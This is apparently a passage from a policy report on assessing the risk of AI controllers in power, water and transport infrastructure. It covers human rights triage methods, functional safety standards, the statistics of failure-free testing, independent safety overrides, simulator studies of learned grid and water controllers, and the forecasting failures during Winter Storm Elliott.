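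HUDERIA does not require teams to end the assessment at this point. It also lets them combine the four variables however they like, so although a careful team would give severity more weight, a team in a hurry could drop the controller from the assessment and still say it had followed the method.

### A benefits tool and a grid tool

An invented example shows how much depends on the way a team combines the variables. A government has enough staff to assess only one of two AI systems this year, a benefits tool or a power grid tool. The benefits tool wrongly refuses benefits to 2,000 people a year. The grid tool has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a power cut that kills 100 people.

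| | Benefits tool | Grid tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Loss of income | Death |
| Scope | 2,000 people a year | 100 deaths, and many more people without power |
| Reversibility | Back payments repair much of the harm | None for those who die |
| Probability | Almost certain | 0.1% a year |
| Expected harm | 2,000 wrongful refusals a year | 0.1 deaths a year |

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For the grid tool, that is 100 deaths times 0.001, or 0.1 deaths a year. In nearly every year nobody would die, but in a rare year 100 people would. Compared with 2,000 wrongful refusals, the grid tool would rank first only if the government considered one death at least as bad as 20,000 refusals.

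If the government instead ranks the tools by how severe the harm would be if each one failed, the grid tool comes first because death is the gravest harm and is irreversible. The benefits tool still ranks high because leaving two thousand people without an income is also a severe harm, and a back payment does not return a home to someone already evicted.

Expected harm is still a sensible measure for many purposes, including deciding how much to spend on a repair. The benefits tool may even cause as many deaths on average, since it too would cause 0.1 deaths a year if one wrongful refusal in 20,000 led to a death. A government that already knew these figures might reasonably fix the benefits tool first.

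At triage, though, nobody knows the figures. The 1 in 1,000 chance is an estimate made before the assessment that would test it. If the true chance were 1 in 50, the grid tool would cause an average of two deaths a year, and its ranking might change completely. Officials can count the benefits tool's many errors, but the grid tool could run for decades without a fatal failure that would help them learn the true rate. If a team cancels the assessment because the estimate is low, it is relying on the number it most needed to check.

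Assessing one operator at a time further obscures the danger. A single grid company using this tool for 20 years would have about a 2% chance of the fatal outage. If 50 companies did so, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one such outage would be 63%. Yet each company could truthfully report that its own risk of disaster was low. The Council of Europe's detailed assessment asks about cumulative harm from several systems working in tandem, but a company that stopped at triage would never reach that question.

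### Putting severity first

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, are clearer about rare disasters. They describe how companies should avoid harming people's rights and respond when harm occurs. The Principles create no legal duties by themselves, though some national laws reflect them.

Under the Principles, a company should judge a harm's severity by its scale, its scope and whether it can be put right. If the company cannot deal with every harm at once, it should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irreversible. Ordinary risk management considers probability alongside severity. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a United Nations guide to the Principles, says that severity is the "predominant factor" for human rights and that low probability alone cannot justify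 giving a severe harm less priority.

Under the guide, a harm can be severe because of only one of the three characteristics, so it need not be both grave and widespread. Harm to life and health will often be clearly severe. The guide counts money as a remedy only as far as it can restore people to their earlier situation, so paying a bereaved family does not make a death reversible. Severity also depends on the risk to people, not to the company, so a grid operator with good insurance still has to treat a fatal outage as severe.

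Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should assess their human rights impact before they start a new activity, before major changes, and at regular intervals. They should consult the people who might be affected. A utility cannot interview 200,000 customers, but it could speak to hospitals and patient groups, and companies may turn to independent experts when direct consultation is impossible. Small companies can use simpler procedures unless they could cause severe harm. This exception is important for water, because a utility with very few staff may supply an entire town.

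HUDERIA takes its definition of severity partly from these Principles, but its triage fits them badly because it allows an assessment to end when harms are judged "unlikely". The two do not directly contradict each other, since the Principles address which harms a company should tackle first and the triage determines whether to keep studying a system at all. In practice, though, a company cannot prioritize a harm it has stopped investigating.

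### A score that limits the role of probability

The original proposal for HUDERIA dealt with this problem more firmly. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, gave each possible harm a score:

**Risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood**

The team scores the gravity of a harm from 1 for minor to 4 for catastrophic, and must assume the worst case. It adds 0.5 points if the harm affects up to 10,000 people, rising to 2 points for more than a million. It then adds a likelihood score, from 1 for "unlikely" to 4 for "very likely". A total of 5 or less means low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

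Suppose the grid serves more than a million people and the benefits tool handles claims from 50,000. The grid tool scores 4 for gravity, 2 for the number affected and 1 for likelihood, for a total of 7, which is high risk. The benefits tool scores 1 for the number affected and 4 for likelihood. Its gravity score is 2 if the team judges the loss of income temporary and 3 if it judges the damage lasting, so its total is 7 or 8. The benefits tool therefore ranks equal to or above the grid tool, but Leslie and colleagues recommend thorough risk management and extensive consultation for both.

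The result differs so much from the expected-harm calculation because the score adds its factors, while that calculation multiplies them. Multiplying 100 deaths by a probability of 0.001 gives only 0.1 expected deaths. Rating a harm "unlikely" instead of "very likely" lowers the score by at most three points and can never cancel out the gravity of the harm.

Leslie and colleagues also added a check on optimistic estimates. If a team rates a harm as unlikely but the total still comes out moderate or high, the team must confirm the low probability with experts and with people who have a stake in the system. The grid company would have to show them where its figure of 1 in 1,000 came from.

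The score has weaknesses. The single rating "unlikely" could cover both a 1 in 50 chance and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, and a blackout affecting 60 million people gets no more points than one affecting two million. The weights are partly arbitrary, and until the later, detailed assessment, reversibility counts only through the wording of the gravity levels. Leslie and colleagues present the score as a provisional aid to judgement.

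The version that the Council of Europe approved omits both the formula and the rule about confirming low probabilities. Each country or project team chooses how to combine the variables. That flexibility makes sense for a method meant for 46 countries and every kind of AI, since a fixed formula would fit some of them badly. But the confirmation rule would have worked with any formula or none, and it was needed more in infrastructure than in most sectors.

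The proposal was also stricter about safety-critical sectors. If an AI system served an essential function in one, the questionnaire automatically recorded a major risk factor and prompted the team to concentrate on the right to life. A team that was unsure whether its system qualified had to find out before continuing. The approved version includes a similar question, but the answer has no automatic effect.

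### Would severity flag everything?

Almost any program in a control room could lead to a death through a long enough chain of events. A wrong weather forecast could leave the grid short of reserve, and a mistake in the staff rota could leave nobody on duty when an alarm sounds. Leslie and colleagues' formula gives any system that might conceivably kill someone a score of at least 5.5, or moderate risk, however remote the chance. A small utility with 20 such programs would have to write 20 assessments, and it would probably write one and copy it for the rest.

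Under the United Nations Guiding Principles, severity is relative, and there is no threshold above which a harm counts as severe. A company compares the harms it has found and starts with the worst, so the dosing controller would come well ahead of the staff rota. This puts the work in a sensible order but doesn't give the company a stopping point, because it is expected to deal with every harm eventually. Ranking by severity also doesn't help much if five tools could each cause deaths. The company would then have to consider probability, and the United Nations accepts in its guide that probability can help to set the order in some circumstances.

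A more practical way to screen systems, which would also suit the EU's failure test, is to look for a realistic path from the fault to the harm and for anything that would interrupt it. If the plant had an independent shut-off valve, for example, an engineer could test it in an afternoon. A team that excludes the controller from further assessment after such a test has a reason that other people can check, unlike a team that excludes it because failure "seems unlikely".

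Under this approach, a low probability of harm could still justify a shorter assessment, but skipping the assessment would require evidence about the safeguards.

### Asking about catastrophe directly

Another solution is to add the loss of infrastructure to the list of harms that every team must consider. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022; revised February 2023) offers such guidance to organisations using NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

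The list covers harm to individuals and groups, and also harm to society, including "damage to or incapacitation of a critical infrastructure sector". That phrase comes from NIST's older guidance on assessing risks to information systems, so the list extends an established idea to AI. A team following it would have to consider a blackout, which a team using HUDERIA's row for private energy might overlook.

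Barrett and colleagues then rate each harm on a five-level scale, also from NIST, that runs from very low to very high. The "high" level already covered loss of life and life-threatening injuries. They added factors that could lead to catastrophe for society, two of which are particularly relevant to infrastructure. One is that systems in several critical services could fail together for the same reason, as they might if many small utilities ran the same faulty model. The other is a badly chosen goal, such as a simple short-term measure used in place of what people really want. A dosing controller that its supplier tuned mainly to save chemicals could have this problem.

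Barrett and colleagues also warn assessors not to consider only the most likely scenarios, and not to ignore a scenario because nobody can yet measure its probability or size. That advice applies to the grid tool, whose 1 in 1,000 figure was a guess. The full guidance is for organisations that already plan substantial assessments, but they suggest that others could turn it into a short set of triage questions.

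The NIST scale has gaps too. Its threshold of losing an entire sector is very high, and cutting off water to 200,000 people would not meet it. The controller would still rate as high if it could kill someone, so the team needs both parts of the scale. The scale also mixes harm to people with harm to the organisation. A company could give a major financial loss the same rating as a death, which the UN's approach would not allow.

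In a separate section on human rights, which follows the UN Guiding Principles, Barrett and colleagues ask how an AI system's decisions could affect the right to life. On the right to an adequate standard of living, they ask about workers who lose their jobs to AI, but not about households that lose water or heating. Even guidance that takes infrastructure failure seriously treats it mainly as a catastrophe for society and hardly at all as a loss of rights for the people who live through it.

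Any team using HUDERIA could close most of these gaps by asking before triage whether a realistic failure could kill people or cut many of them off from power, water or transport, and which tested safeguard would prevent it. The Council of Europe invites users to adapt its resources, so teams can add this question without waiting for a new edition. A utility would find it hard to identify the safeguard, because a human rights team seldom knows whether a backup valve is independent of the controller it is supposed to check.

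## What safety engineering and security rules can show about an AI controller

A well-designed plant can be kept safe without AI laws or human rights assessments, and many engineers would say the same of infrastructure in general. For decades they have designed plants on the assumption that controls will sometimes fail, and power and water companies must also follow rules on security and resilience. If an independent valve closes whenever the water turns cloudy, it matters much less whether any law recognises the dosing software as dangerous. But somebody still has to check that the plant is well designed and that the AI has not changed what its protection must cope with.

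### How engineers plan for a controller that fails

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working when something goes wrong. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, applies to electrical and electronic equipment, including software. Industries such as rail and chemicals have their own versions. Regulators and customers often insist on IEC 61508, although it is not a law.

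Engineers first list hazardous events, such as cloudy water leaving the plant, and judge how likely and serious each one is. If the risk is too high, they first try to remove the hazard by changing the design, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to users.

A safety function, such as closing the outlet valve, must be more reliable when the risk is greater. IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, equates level 4 with one failure in 100,000 years, but the level's range starts at about one in 11,000 years. Engineers rate equipment that seldom has to act, such as the outlet valve, by how often it fails when needed. It must work more than nine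 times in ten at level 1 and more than 99 times in 100 at level 2.

An ordinary controller has no such rating. Unless its supplier builds it to the standard, engineers are not allowed to assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), and they must design the protection accordingly. This applies whether the controller uses a learned model or a formula. The best argument for leaving infrastructure AI to safety engineers is that they never fully trusted the ordinary controller, so they do not need to trust the model that replaces it.

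The argument has two limits. First, many waterworks have no protection designed to this standard. Second, under the standard, engineers can't assume that a controller will fail less often than once in 11 years, but a learned model could fail much more often in an unfamiliar flood. The valve would then have to act more often than its designers planned.

### What the standards say about machine learning

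The most detailed international guidance on AI in safety systems is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. The report notes that mature safety standards do not yet deal with AI and that some forbid it. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, railways do not currently use AI for jobs such as detecting an obstacle on the track, where an error could kill.

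TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes by how far engineers can show that it is safe. Existing standards are enough to develop and review Class I technology. Class II needs extra methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Deep learning usually belongs in Class II or III.

A separate scale, from A to D, describes how a plant uses the AI. Level A covers AI inside a protection system, and level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing one. Level C covers AI that is outside the protection system but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the system has to act. Level D covers AI that engineers have isolated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function.

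The dosing controller belongs at level C if bad doses make the valve close more often. Safety engineers would have to consider it even if its supplier sold it purely to save chemicals. This test is wider than the one the European Commission's draft guidelines apply to infrastructure. Level C also assumes that the model has finished learning before the plant uses it, so a controller that kept learning from the river as it ran would not fit.

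Learned models are hard to check because nobody writes down in advance exactly what they should do. With conventional software, an engineer can usually trace each hazard to the code or equipment that deals with it, and test that part separately. In a learned model, the training data takes the place of the specification, and TR 5469 warns that "what is not in the data cannot be learned." If the supplier adds examples of floods to correct one weakness, the model's behaviour in a drought may also change.

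TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. BSI, the British standards body, says the reason for the project is that existing standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body, the requirements will cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect a system run by AI. The work is at a fairly late stage. Comments on a draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

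*Standardizing AI Risk Assessments for Critical Infrastructure*, a blog post from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), finds that no single standard yet fully covers the assessment of AI in infrastructure control systems. For reinforcement learning, in which software is trained by trial and error to earn a reward, *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) favours an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This suits a waterworks well because the argument can include the valve, the staff and the river as well as the model. But an assurance case is only as good as its evidence, and the obvious evidence, a long record without failures, is very hard to get.

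### Why a clean record proves so little

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a controller failing at that rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

**e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ**

For one failure in ten million hours, the limit for level 3, the answer is about 30 million hours without a failure.

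| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Time at one site | Time at 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |

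One failure during the test raises the requirement for level 3 from 30 million hours to about 47 million. If all 43 treatment plants on South Korea's list ran the same model, together they would need about 80 years to collect 30 million hours.

The 12-week official verification of KICT's dosing system lasted about 2,000 hours. By the same formula, even a trial of that length with no dangerous failures can rule out only dangerous failure rates higher than about one a month. The verification could still show that the system worked in ordinary conditions.

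Spreading the test over 1,000 sites seems to solve the problem only if the model stays the same. If the supplier retrains it every three months, each version runs for about 2.2 million hours across all the sites. That is enough to show a rate below one in 730,000 hours, but far too little to show one below one in ten million. Ten more years of retraining would not help, since the evidence starts again with each new version. Even after a small update, it is hard to establish that most of the old evidence still applies, because new data can alter a model's behaviour anywhere. Operators still need to update their models, and TR 5469 advises them to plan for this from the earliest stages of design.

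The sites must also fail independently. For example, all 1,000 plants might be in one region, and their shared model might give a dangerous dose whenever a once-in-50-years flood occurs. There is about a 93% chance that no such flood would occur during a 3.4-year test, so the model would probably pass with a perfect record even though its true failure rate is more than 20 times the limit. When the flood came, every plant would fail in the same week. A thousand plants on different continents would provide much better evidence.

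Testing alone cannot prove that conventional software fails only once in ten million hours either, and nobody held the operator with the reference table to that standard. A learned controller that makes one dangerous error in 20 years may be much better than a tired person who makes one every two years. But engineers can support their tests of conventional software with a specification and a code review, and an operator can often see that a reading makes no sense.

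Engineers can also deliberately look for rare failures. TR 5469 suggests giving a severe event more weight in the test data than its frequency would justify. A supplier could simulate 10,000 floods in a week, which would reveal far more about how the controller handles floods than years of calm operation. The results would depend on how well the simulator represents a real flood, and somebody would first have to think of the dangerous conditions to simulate.

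### An independent system that overrides the AI

The usual solution is to let the AI run the process within limits that a separate, conventional system enforces, as the second turbidity meter and the outlet valve do at the waterworks. Other designs limit the AI's commands in advance, for example by refusing any dose outside a set range. Some switch to an ordinary controller when the AI's inputs look unlike its training data. TR 5469 also describes taking a vote among several different models, though models trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

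Suppose the AI controller would send out unsafe water once every ten years, and the valve fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, unsafe water reaches the city about once in 1,000 years. That is roughly one failure in nine million hours, a rate the operator could never demonstrate by testing the controller. The valve is much easier to test. By the same formula, about 300 successful closures in a row would show with 95% confidence that the valve fails less than one time in 100. Because the override makes testing practical, though still tedious, a regulator who could check only one thing at the plant should probably check the valve.

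The calculation assumes that the controller and the valve fail independently. Suppose both rely on one turbidity meter, and faults in that meter cause a tenth of the controller's dangerous errors. When the meter wrongly shows clear water, the controller underdoses and the valve stays open. Unsafe water now gets through about once in 90 years instead of once in 1,000, although neither the model nor the valve has become less reliable. Shared power supplies and maintenance errors can also make both fail together.

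Engineers can also set the limits wrongly. Loose limits allow harmful actions, while very tight ones leave the AI doing little more than following them. The operator then loses the benefit it paid for and may be tempted to relax the limits. The right limit also depends on how fast the process responds. In water treatment, a wrong dose may take hours to show up at the outlet, and by then a tank could be full of badly treated water, so the override has to act while there is still time to recover.

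Some harm builds up even when every reading stays within its limit. Chlorine kills germs but also reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking high levels of these by-products to cancers and cardiovascular disease. A controller that kept chlorine near the top of its permitted range for years might never trigger an alarm. A grid controller could also keep a transformer just below its temperature limit and gradually wear out its insulation. Because a valve cannot track averages and trends, someone has to review them to detect such harm.

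Putting a system into a safe state can also cause harm when people depend on the service it provides. IEC 61508 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. Turning off a chemical reactor usually prevents all of these, but closing a city's water main to prevent poisoning leaves hospitals and homes without water. A well-tested valve therefore protects well against contamination, but to guard against loss of supply the plant also needs stored water, a second source or a controller that staff can run by hand.

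### Experiments with learned controllers

Recent experiments, nearly all in simulators, provide some evidence of how learned controllers and overrides perform together. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five language models on restoring power after a fault in a local grid. Once equipment had isolated the damaged section, each model had to operate switches to reconnect as many customers as possible. It could request sensor readings, customer reports and crew inspections, some of which were missing or wrong. Before the simulator connected a new supply route, a conventional program called a guard calculated the effect on voltages and line loads and blocked any action that would have broken the limits.

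The models played 78,750 episodes. The guard blocked 15,706 actions, and no unsafe action took effect. When the researchers replayed the blocked actions without the guard, 96.4% violated a physical limit, often by overloading a line or transformer.

The researchers also scored each episode from 0 (as good as the best plan they could find) to 1 (no better than doing nothing). Every model scored 0 in at least half its episodes but at least 0.81 in its worst 5%. An operator who looked only at typical results would have missed how badly the models sometimes performed. When the data was noisy, two conventional methods averaged 0.054 and 0.060, better than the best language model's 0.089.

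The five models were small and dated from 2024 and early 2025, so today's best models would probably propose fewer unsafe actions. The guard's perfect record may be harder to reproduce on a real grid, because it checked each action against the true state of the simulated grid, whereas a real guard would have to rely on measurements, which can be wrong or missing. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that this difference mattered in experiments on general control tasks, where a valid safety filter prevented every violation and an approximate one only reduced the number.

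Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, removed a line from a small simulated grid and compared controllers over up to 200 steps. A plain learned controller lasted about 50 steps on average. Adding a shield that simulated each action one step ahead and blocked dangerous ones raised this to 158, but the most heavily loaded line still reached 114% of its limit. A likely reason is that the shield replaced a blocked action with no action, which does not help if the grid is already overloaded.

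A differently structured controller with the same kind of shield lasted all 200 steps and stayed within the limits. This is weak evidence, because the paper is plainly an unfinished draft, the stress test had only 20 episodes, and on a larger grid the plain controller did almost as well as the full design. It still illustrates that blocking bad actions does not ensure that a controller finds a good one.

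Rare failures also appear in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026). On a simulated 14-substation grid, a standard learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 1,679 of 2,017 five-minute steps, or just under six days of a seven-day week. The paper's method, which builds in knowledge of the physics, lasted the full week in the test. However, the test used only five unseen weeks, so even a perfect result is weak evidence that the method would last through other weeks.

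Some AI controllers reduce voltage violations. *PowerZooJax* (2026) compares ways of controlling voltage on a local grid. Under tightened voltage limits, violations occurred in 8.73 steps per episode with no control, 5.97 with a simple conventional rule and 4.91 with the best learned controllers. A version trained specifically to respect limits did worse, at 7.94, so a model still needs testing even if its supplier says it was trained for safety. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that a learned controller cut the proportion of voltage violations from between 0.015 and 0.043 to below 0.005. Blocking all learned control could therefore result in more voltage violations than necessary.

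Human corrections can make a model look safer than it is. In *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), human guidance corrected a model's actions during training when it was about to break a voltage limit. The paper cautions that the resulting safety record does not by itself show that the model would be safe without that guidance. The same caution applies to any plant where good operators quietly fix the AI's mistakes. A company that cut its night shift because of such a record would be removing the operators whose corrections produced it.

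#### Water treatment

Experiments on water systems are even further from ordinary operation. Monsia and colleagues point out that researchers cannot experiment on a working drinking-water network because people depend on it. They instead trained controllers to add chlorine at five points in a simulated network, using readings from 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters. To save time, they did most of the training on a neural network that imitated the simulator, then checked the best controllers in the full simulator.

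The controllers learned to use little chlorine, spread it evenly, avoid abrupt changes and stay within safe concentrations. They did not learn to reduce infection risk directly, because that risk depended on random contamination events that Monsia and colleagues could not score at each step. The researchers measured it afterwards instead. Their choice was reasonable and they are open about it, but it shows that a controller can have sensible targets that omit the main reason for adding chlorine.

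In *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility*, Yunus, Jalla and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for the tanks in which a large American wastewater plant turns sludge into gas. They used a detailed computer model of the plant and then a year of its records, estimating the 30 to 40% or so that were missing. The controller appeared to produce 2.7% more gas than the operators had. But after allowing for differences between the model and the plant, they put the probability of any gain at only 0.524, or about even.

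They also kept the recorded condition of the tanks fixed while changing the controller's decisions. This made the comparison fair, but it meant a decision that slowly upset a tank could not make the following weeks worse. The method would therefore miss the kind of gradual harm that an override also misses.

*Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems*, a review of water filtration, finds that researchers have tested many learned controllers only against computer models. The controllers could perform worse in a real plant, where sensors are noisy and membranes age. *Transforming Prediction into Decision* reports one exception, a field test of closed-loop control in wastewater treatment. Over 20 treatment cycles, the system cut costs by 26.9% and kept ammonia below 5 milligrams per litre. However, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as one cycle in seven.

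### What security and resilience rules check

Infrastructure companies also have to follow security rules, which mainly protect the controller from people who might tamper with it or shut it down. Compliance with these rules is not evidence that the model is sound, meaning that it gives safe doses when nobody interferes with it. The model can still misjudge a flood even if the company encrypts it, restricts access to it and logs every command.

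In its factsheet, CISC, Australia's infrastructure security centre, lists the reliability of AI separately from attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. It tells operators to avoid relying on AI output for critical systems. But most of its detailed advice concerns suppliers, data and cybersecurity, and it does not suggest an acceptable error rate for a model.

The EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services, the NIS2 directive, covers most medium-sized and large companies in energy, transport and water. These companies must manage the risks to their computer systems with measures such as backups, crisis plans, access controls and checks on suppliers. Senior managers must approve the measures. For the most important companies, the maximum fine is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

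EU lawmakers wanted NIS2 to make companies prepare for system failures and human error as well as attacks, so a regulator could reasonably apply it to a dosing controller that crashes. It is harder to apply to a controller that runs normally but chooses a bad dose, because the controller's data is intact and its software is available. None of the measures listed in the directive requires a company to find out how often a model is wrong.

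The Critical Entities Resilience Directive is more promising because it concerns the service itself. It applies to designated operators, whose AI the European Commission would also treat as high-risk. They must assess the natural and human-made risks, including accidents, that could disrupt their service. The first assessment is due within nine months of an operator learning of its designation, and later ones at least every four years. Operators must then take measures to prevent disruption, limit its effects and recover. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify these operators, so many of the first assessments are not due until 2027.

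This duty easily covers a model that fails in a flood, but the directive does not specifically require the operator to examine the model. It also leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. A company could miss a software error if its resilience team leaves software to the security team and the security team looks only for intruders.

North America has the strongest rules for electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, which regulators enforce across the United States and much of Canada. Its operating standards require grid operators to keep the system stable even if it suddenly loses a major line or power station, and to reassess the system's condition at least every 30 minutes. Operators also need a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind those assessments. These rules apply whether a person or an AI suggested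 the last action, and they limit the damage from a bad forecast much more than labelling the software could.

These rules generally do not cover the local lines that deliver power to homes, where many experiments on learned control are set. NERC's separate cybersecurity standards require operators to control changes to important computer systems and check that a change has not weakened security. If a supplier retrained a model, the operator could pass that check without knowing whether the new version forecasts less accurately than the old one.

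The official guidance led by CISA deals with soundness more directly than the binding security rules do. It advises operators to find out what conditions make an AI system fail, limit AI that controls equipment without a person involved, and update their safety procedures to cover the new kinds of failure AI brings. It also says suppliers should tell customers when they discover that a product can give bad advice, which would help every plant running the same model. CISA acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, not industrial equipment.

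Its worked example is less convincing. An imaginary company considers AI that would predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The example lists only the risk that the company might replace equipment too early, although a missed failure could leave people without power. The measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. A company could meet all three in an ordinary year and still not know how many failures the system would miss.

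Even without a new AI law, regulators could use the resilience directive to treat a model's errors as one of the accidents that a designated water company must assess. They could then ask when the company last tested the outlet valve, which sensors the valve shares with the controller, how the model has changed since the last assessment, and how long the city could manage without water once the valve closed.

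## How an AI error becomes a power, water or transport failure

A model's mistake usually cuts off power or water only when something else also goes wrong, such as a power station failing the same evening, staff missing the error, or a backup not working. The danger is greatest when conditions differ from the model's training data, when operators stop checking its advice, when many operators depend on the same software, or when one failed service brings down another. Most well-documented failures involved no AI, so they show in detail how an error spreads but serve as analogies rather than proof.

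### A bad forecast and a failed power station

Suppose a grid serving 10,000 megawatts (MW) of demand holds 1,000 MW of reserve. An AI tool's demand forecast is 700 MW too low, so operators use 700 MW of the reserve to cover the difference. Then an 800 MW power station fails. Only 300 MW of reserve is left, so the operators have to disconnect 500 MW of demand, equivalent to 250,000 homes using 2 kilowatts each.

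**Load shed = forecast error + lost generation − reserve** (or zero, if the reserve covers both)

| What happens | Reserve needed | Load shed | Homes cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right and the station fails | 800 MW | 0 | 0 |
| The forecast is 700 MW too low and no station fails | 700 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Both go wrong | 1,500 MW | 500 MW | 250,000 |
| Both go wrong after the operator has cut the reserve to 900 MW | 1,500 MW | 600 MW | 300,000 |

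The 250,000 homes lose power because the forecast is wrong and a power station is lost, and neither failure alone would have cut them off. The European Commission's draft guidelines leave a tool that forecasts grid imbalances out of the high-risk category on the grounds that it has no direct link to harm. But the bad forecast contributes to the power cut in the same way as the loss of the power station, which anyone would call a direct link.

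Grids hold reserve because forecasts are wrong every day, but the reserve covers errors only up to a limit the operator can calculate. If a grid has 1,000 MW of reserve and must be able to cover the loss of an 800 MW station, it can absorb a forecast error of 200 MW. Beyond that, each megawatt of error becomes a megawatt of lost supply if the station fails. Anyone assessing the tool should therefore check how often its forecasts are wrong by more than 200 MW, and whether this happens when power stations are also likely to fail.

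An AI forecasting error is more likely to coincide with a power station failure when the same conditions can cause both. Suppose a forecast is wrong by 700 MW on one day in 100, and a station fails on one day in 100. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in 27 years. But severe cold can both make a forecasting model less accurate and freeze a power station. If the chance of a station failure rises to one in five on days when the forecast is badly wrong, the two coincide about every 16 months.

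Several safeguards would stop the forecast error from causing a blackout. The operator could hold another 500 MW of reserve whenever the weather is unlike anything in the model's data, or compare the forecast with one made by a different method. If a few hours passed before the station failed, staff could start other plants and rebuild the reserve. A neighbouring grid could send 500 MW, unless it was also short of power, and factories could agree in advance to use less power in return for payment. Load shedding is the last resort because it cuts off some customers' power, which the other safeguards are meant to prevent.

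### Conditions outside the training data

Something similar happened in December 2022, when Winter Storm Elliott brought sudden, severe cold to much of the United States. PJM, which runs a large grid in the east of the country, expected demand to peak at around 127,000 MW on 23 December. The actual peak was 136,010 MW, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). Power stations were also failing, and from about 14:00 PJM was losing roughly another 1,800 MW of supply every hour. It had little or no warning of 92% of the failures.

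PJM had started the day with some 30,000 MW more capacity than it expected to need, but its reserves fell to about 1,500 MW at one point that morning. The forecast error of about 9,000 MW used up less than a third of the original margin. PJM called up more generators, asked the public to save electricity and used schemes that reward customers for reducing demand. These measures were enough to avoid cutting anyone off.

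FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by staff of the federal energy regulator and the body that writes grid standards, found that 90,500 MW of generation was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst point. Grid operators in the southeast cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand in total, though not all at once. One of them, Duke Energy Carolinas, had underestimated demand by around 10%, according to the consultancy ScottMadden. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) attributes another utility's rolling blackouts to failed or weakened power stations, curtailed imports and the withdrawal of shared backup capacity, rather than to forecast error.

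The forecasts failed because conditions were unlike those in the models' historical data, which can happen to any model that learns from the past. PJM told S&P Global (2023) that its model "had never seen the conditions" of 23 December, when a record fall in temperature coincided with a holiday and a weekend. The operator of the central US grid found no comparable day in its historical December data. Forecast errors reached 9%, against a usual target of no more than 3%. New England's forecast of peak demand was accurate, perhaps because the weather there was less unusual. S&P Global calls these systems algorithms, not AI, but operators had trained them on historical data, so an AI forecaster could fail in the same way.

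The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, upgraded its main forecasting software two weeks before the storm. ERCOT says the upgrade made the forecasts count the effect of holidays twice. Itron, the supplier, denies that its software was at fault and says ERCOT relied on other forecasts because it had not had time to test the new features. Actual demand on 22 December was 5,883 MW higher than ERCOT had predicted. Not relying on an untested model was prudent, but an ERCOT forecaster later reported that the backup system had made larger errors than Itron's models would have.

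Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for both federal and Texas regulators, told S&P Global that operators are wrong to judge forecasts by their average error, because what matters is "the misses". Her criticism also applies to newer AI tools such as Great Britain's solar forecaster, which has a lower average error than the operator's 2021 model and should let the grid hold less reserve. That saves money on most days, but if the tool's worst errors have not shrunk as much as its average error, the grid will have less reserve left when one occurs. In the last row of the reserve table, cutting the reserve by 100 MW leaves another 50,000 homes without power.

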